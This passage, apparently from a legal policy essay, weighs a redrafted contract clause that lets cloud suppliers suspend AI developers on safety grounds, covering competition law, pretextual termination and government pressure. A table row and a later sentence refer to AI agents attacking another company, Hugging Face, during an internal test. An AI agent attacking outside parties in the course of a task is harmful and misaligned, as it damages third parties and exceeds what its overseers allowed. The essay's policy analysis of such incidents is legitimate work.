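| Case | Standard terms | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories find that a model could help a novice make a weapon | The supplier may be able to suspend, depending on how a court reads the wording | The suppliers must stop serving it |
| Agents attack another company during an internal test | The supplier may suspend once it learns of the attack | The emergency exception applies, but the supplier still has to learn of the attack |
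| A supplier wants a rival's customers | It may look for a pretext in a broad trigger | It cannot claim a safety ground without both findings |
| An official wants the developer cut off for keeping its safety limits | AWS may terminate to comply with a government request | The request is not a safety ground, but AWS's separate right remains unless the contract removes it |

The clause would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because it applies to models about to go on sale and the agents were running in an internal test.

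Suppliers would also struggle to suspend only one model, because they can't see which model a customer is running. The developer could agree to keep each covered model in a separate account and certify that it had done so. A false certificate would be an ordinary breach of contract, and proving it would be much easier than proving that a model has a dangerous ability.

The good-faith protection would bind the developer but not its customers, who might still sue a supplier over a lost service. Only a statute could protect the supplier from everyone. Congress dealt with the Prodigy problem in 1996 by passing a statute that lets online services remove material in good faith without becoming liable for doing so.

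A developer might accept the clause because limiting when suppliers may act makes the developer's service more predictable for customers. It would have less reason to agree if it still had to pay for the idle machines. If the supplier waived those payments, it would have a financial reason to hope that the second laboratory cleared the model.

### Rivals, competition law and officials

American competition law usually lets one company choose its customers, but suppliers that agree among themselves to cut off a competitor run a serious risk of breaking it. The aim of protecting public safety may not excuse them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

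The redrafted clause would reduce this risk by having the laboratory notify each supplier separately, so that Amazon and Google need not discuss Anthropic with each other. Heim and colleagues raise a similar concern about providers sharing information on customers' training runs. But the suppliers would still have adopted the same clause, and a court might ask whether they had agreed to do so. A law requiring the clause would be safer for them than a private agreement.

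Rivals could also try to control the test. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association whose fire safety code many American governments had adopted. Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approving plastic conduit, and the proposal to approve it failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to give Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, antitrust immunity for its part in this. If Google or OpenAI helped to set the limits that Anthropic's models had to meet, it would be similarly tempted. The laboratories should therefore publish their methods, and no developer or supplier should be able to choose the limits alone.

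Officials might put pressure on the laboratories instead of the suppliers. A laboratory that depends on government contracts could face the kind of threat that the Pentagon made to Anthropic. Publishing every official request would help. Under *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a developer could also sue an official who coerced a laboratory into punishing the developer for its speech, though winning might take months.

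The clause also leaves a supplier's other rights in place. SpaceX could sign it, wait for the lock-in periods to end, and then give Anthropic 90 days' notice without any finding. A developer that wanted real protection from a rival's pretext would also have to negotiate away termination for convenience, and probably pay for that.
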